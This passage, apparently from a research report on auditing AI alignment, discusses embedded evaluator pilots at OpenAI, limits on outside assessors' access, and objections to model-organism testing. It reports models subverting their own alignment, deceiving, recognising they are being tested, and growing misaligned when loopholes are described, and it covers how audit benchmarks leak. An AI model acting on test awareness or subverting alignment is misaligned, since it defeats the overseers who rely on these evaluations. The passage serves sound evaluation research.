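Outside evaluators have recently gained some of the access this would require. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment, and whether training encourages this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators verify or falsify developers' stated safety claims, which is also the purpose of a sealed audit. Neither pilot is a sealed audit yet, because that would also require the developer to retrain models on an outsider's instructions.

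Outside assessors' access to models remains uncertain. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get to test either company's new models, although AISI has since published results on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

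### Objections to these tests

Small open models may not show the behaviours that matter in frontier models. Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test in 96% of runs at AISI, and a 7-billion-parameter model probably can't reason about its situation in the same way. Factors other than size also matter. GPT-OSS 120B was the largest model that Golechha and colleagues trained in the runs where a prompt described the loopholes, yet its misalignment hardly increased. Running each design at 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters would show whether detection gets harder as models grow. Failures on small models are useful even where successes are not, because developers have little reason to rely on a tool for a larger model if it misses known behaviours in a 7B one.

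Planted cases may also differ from real ones. Golechha and colleagues reason that similar training should produce roughly similar internal representations, so they suggest judging a model organism partly by whether it acquired its behaviour in a way that could plausibly happen in real training. The reinforcement learning and natural-fault designs meet this standard better than most finetuned organisms. They would also show whether planted models are a good guide to which tool to use. If the same tools perform best on planted and natural behaviours, testers can mostly use the cheaper planted models.

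A public benchmark becomes less useful once developers tune tools to it or a model learns the answers in training. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing their recipes and code but keeping the current behaviours secret, and by planting new ones for each round. They can also run the auditing agent without access to any of the models. If it still names the planted behaviours more often than an agent that has never seen the benchmark, the answers have probably leaked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that health checks have a similar weakness, because researchers can optimise a model organism for the checks without making it more realistic. Keeping some checks private would help there too.
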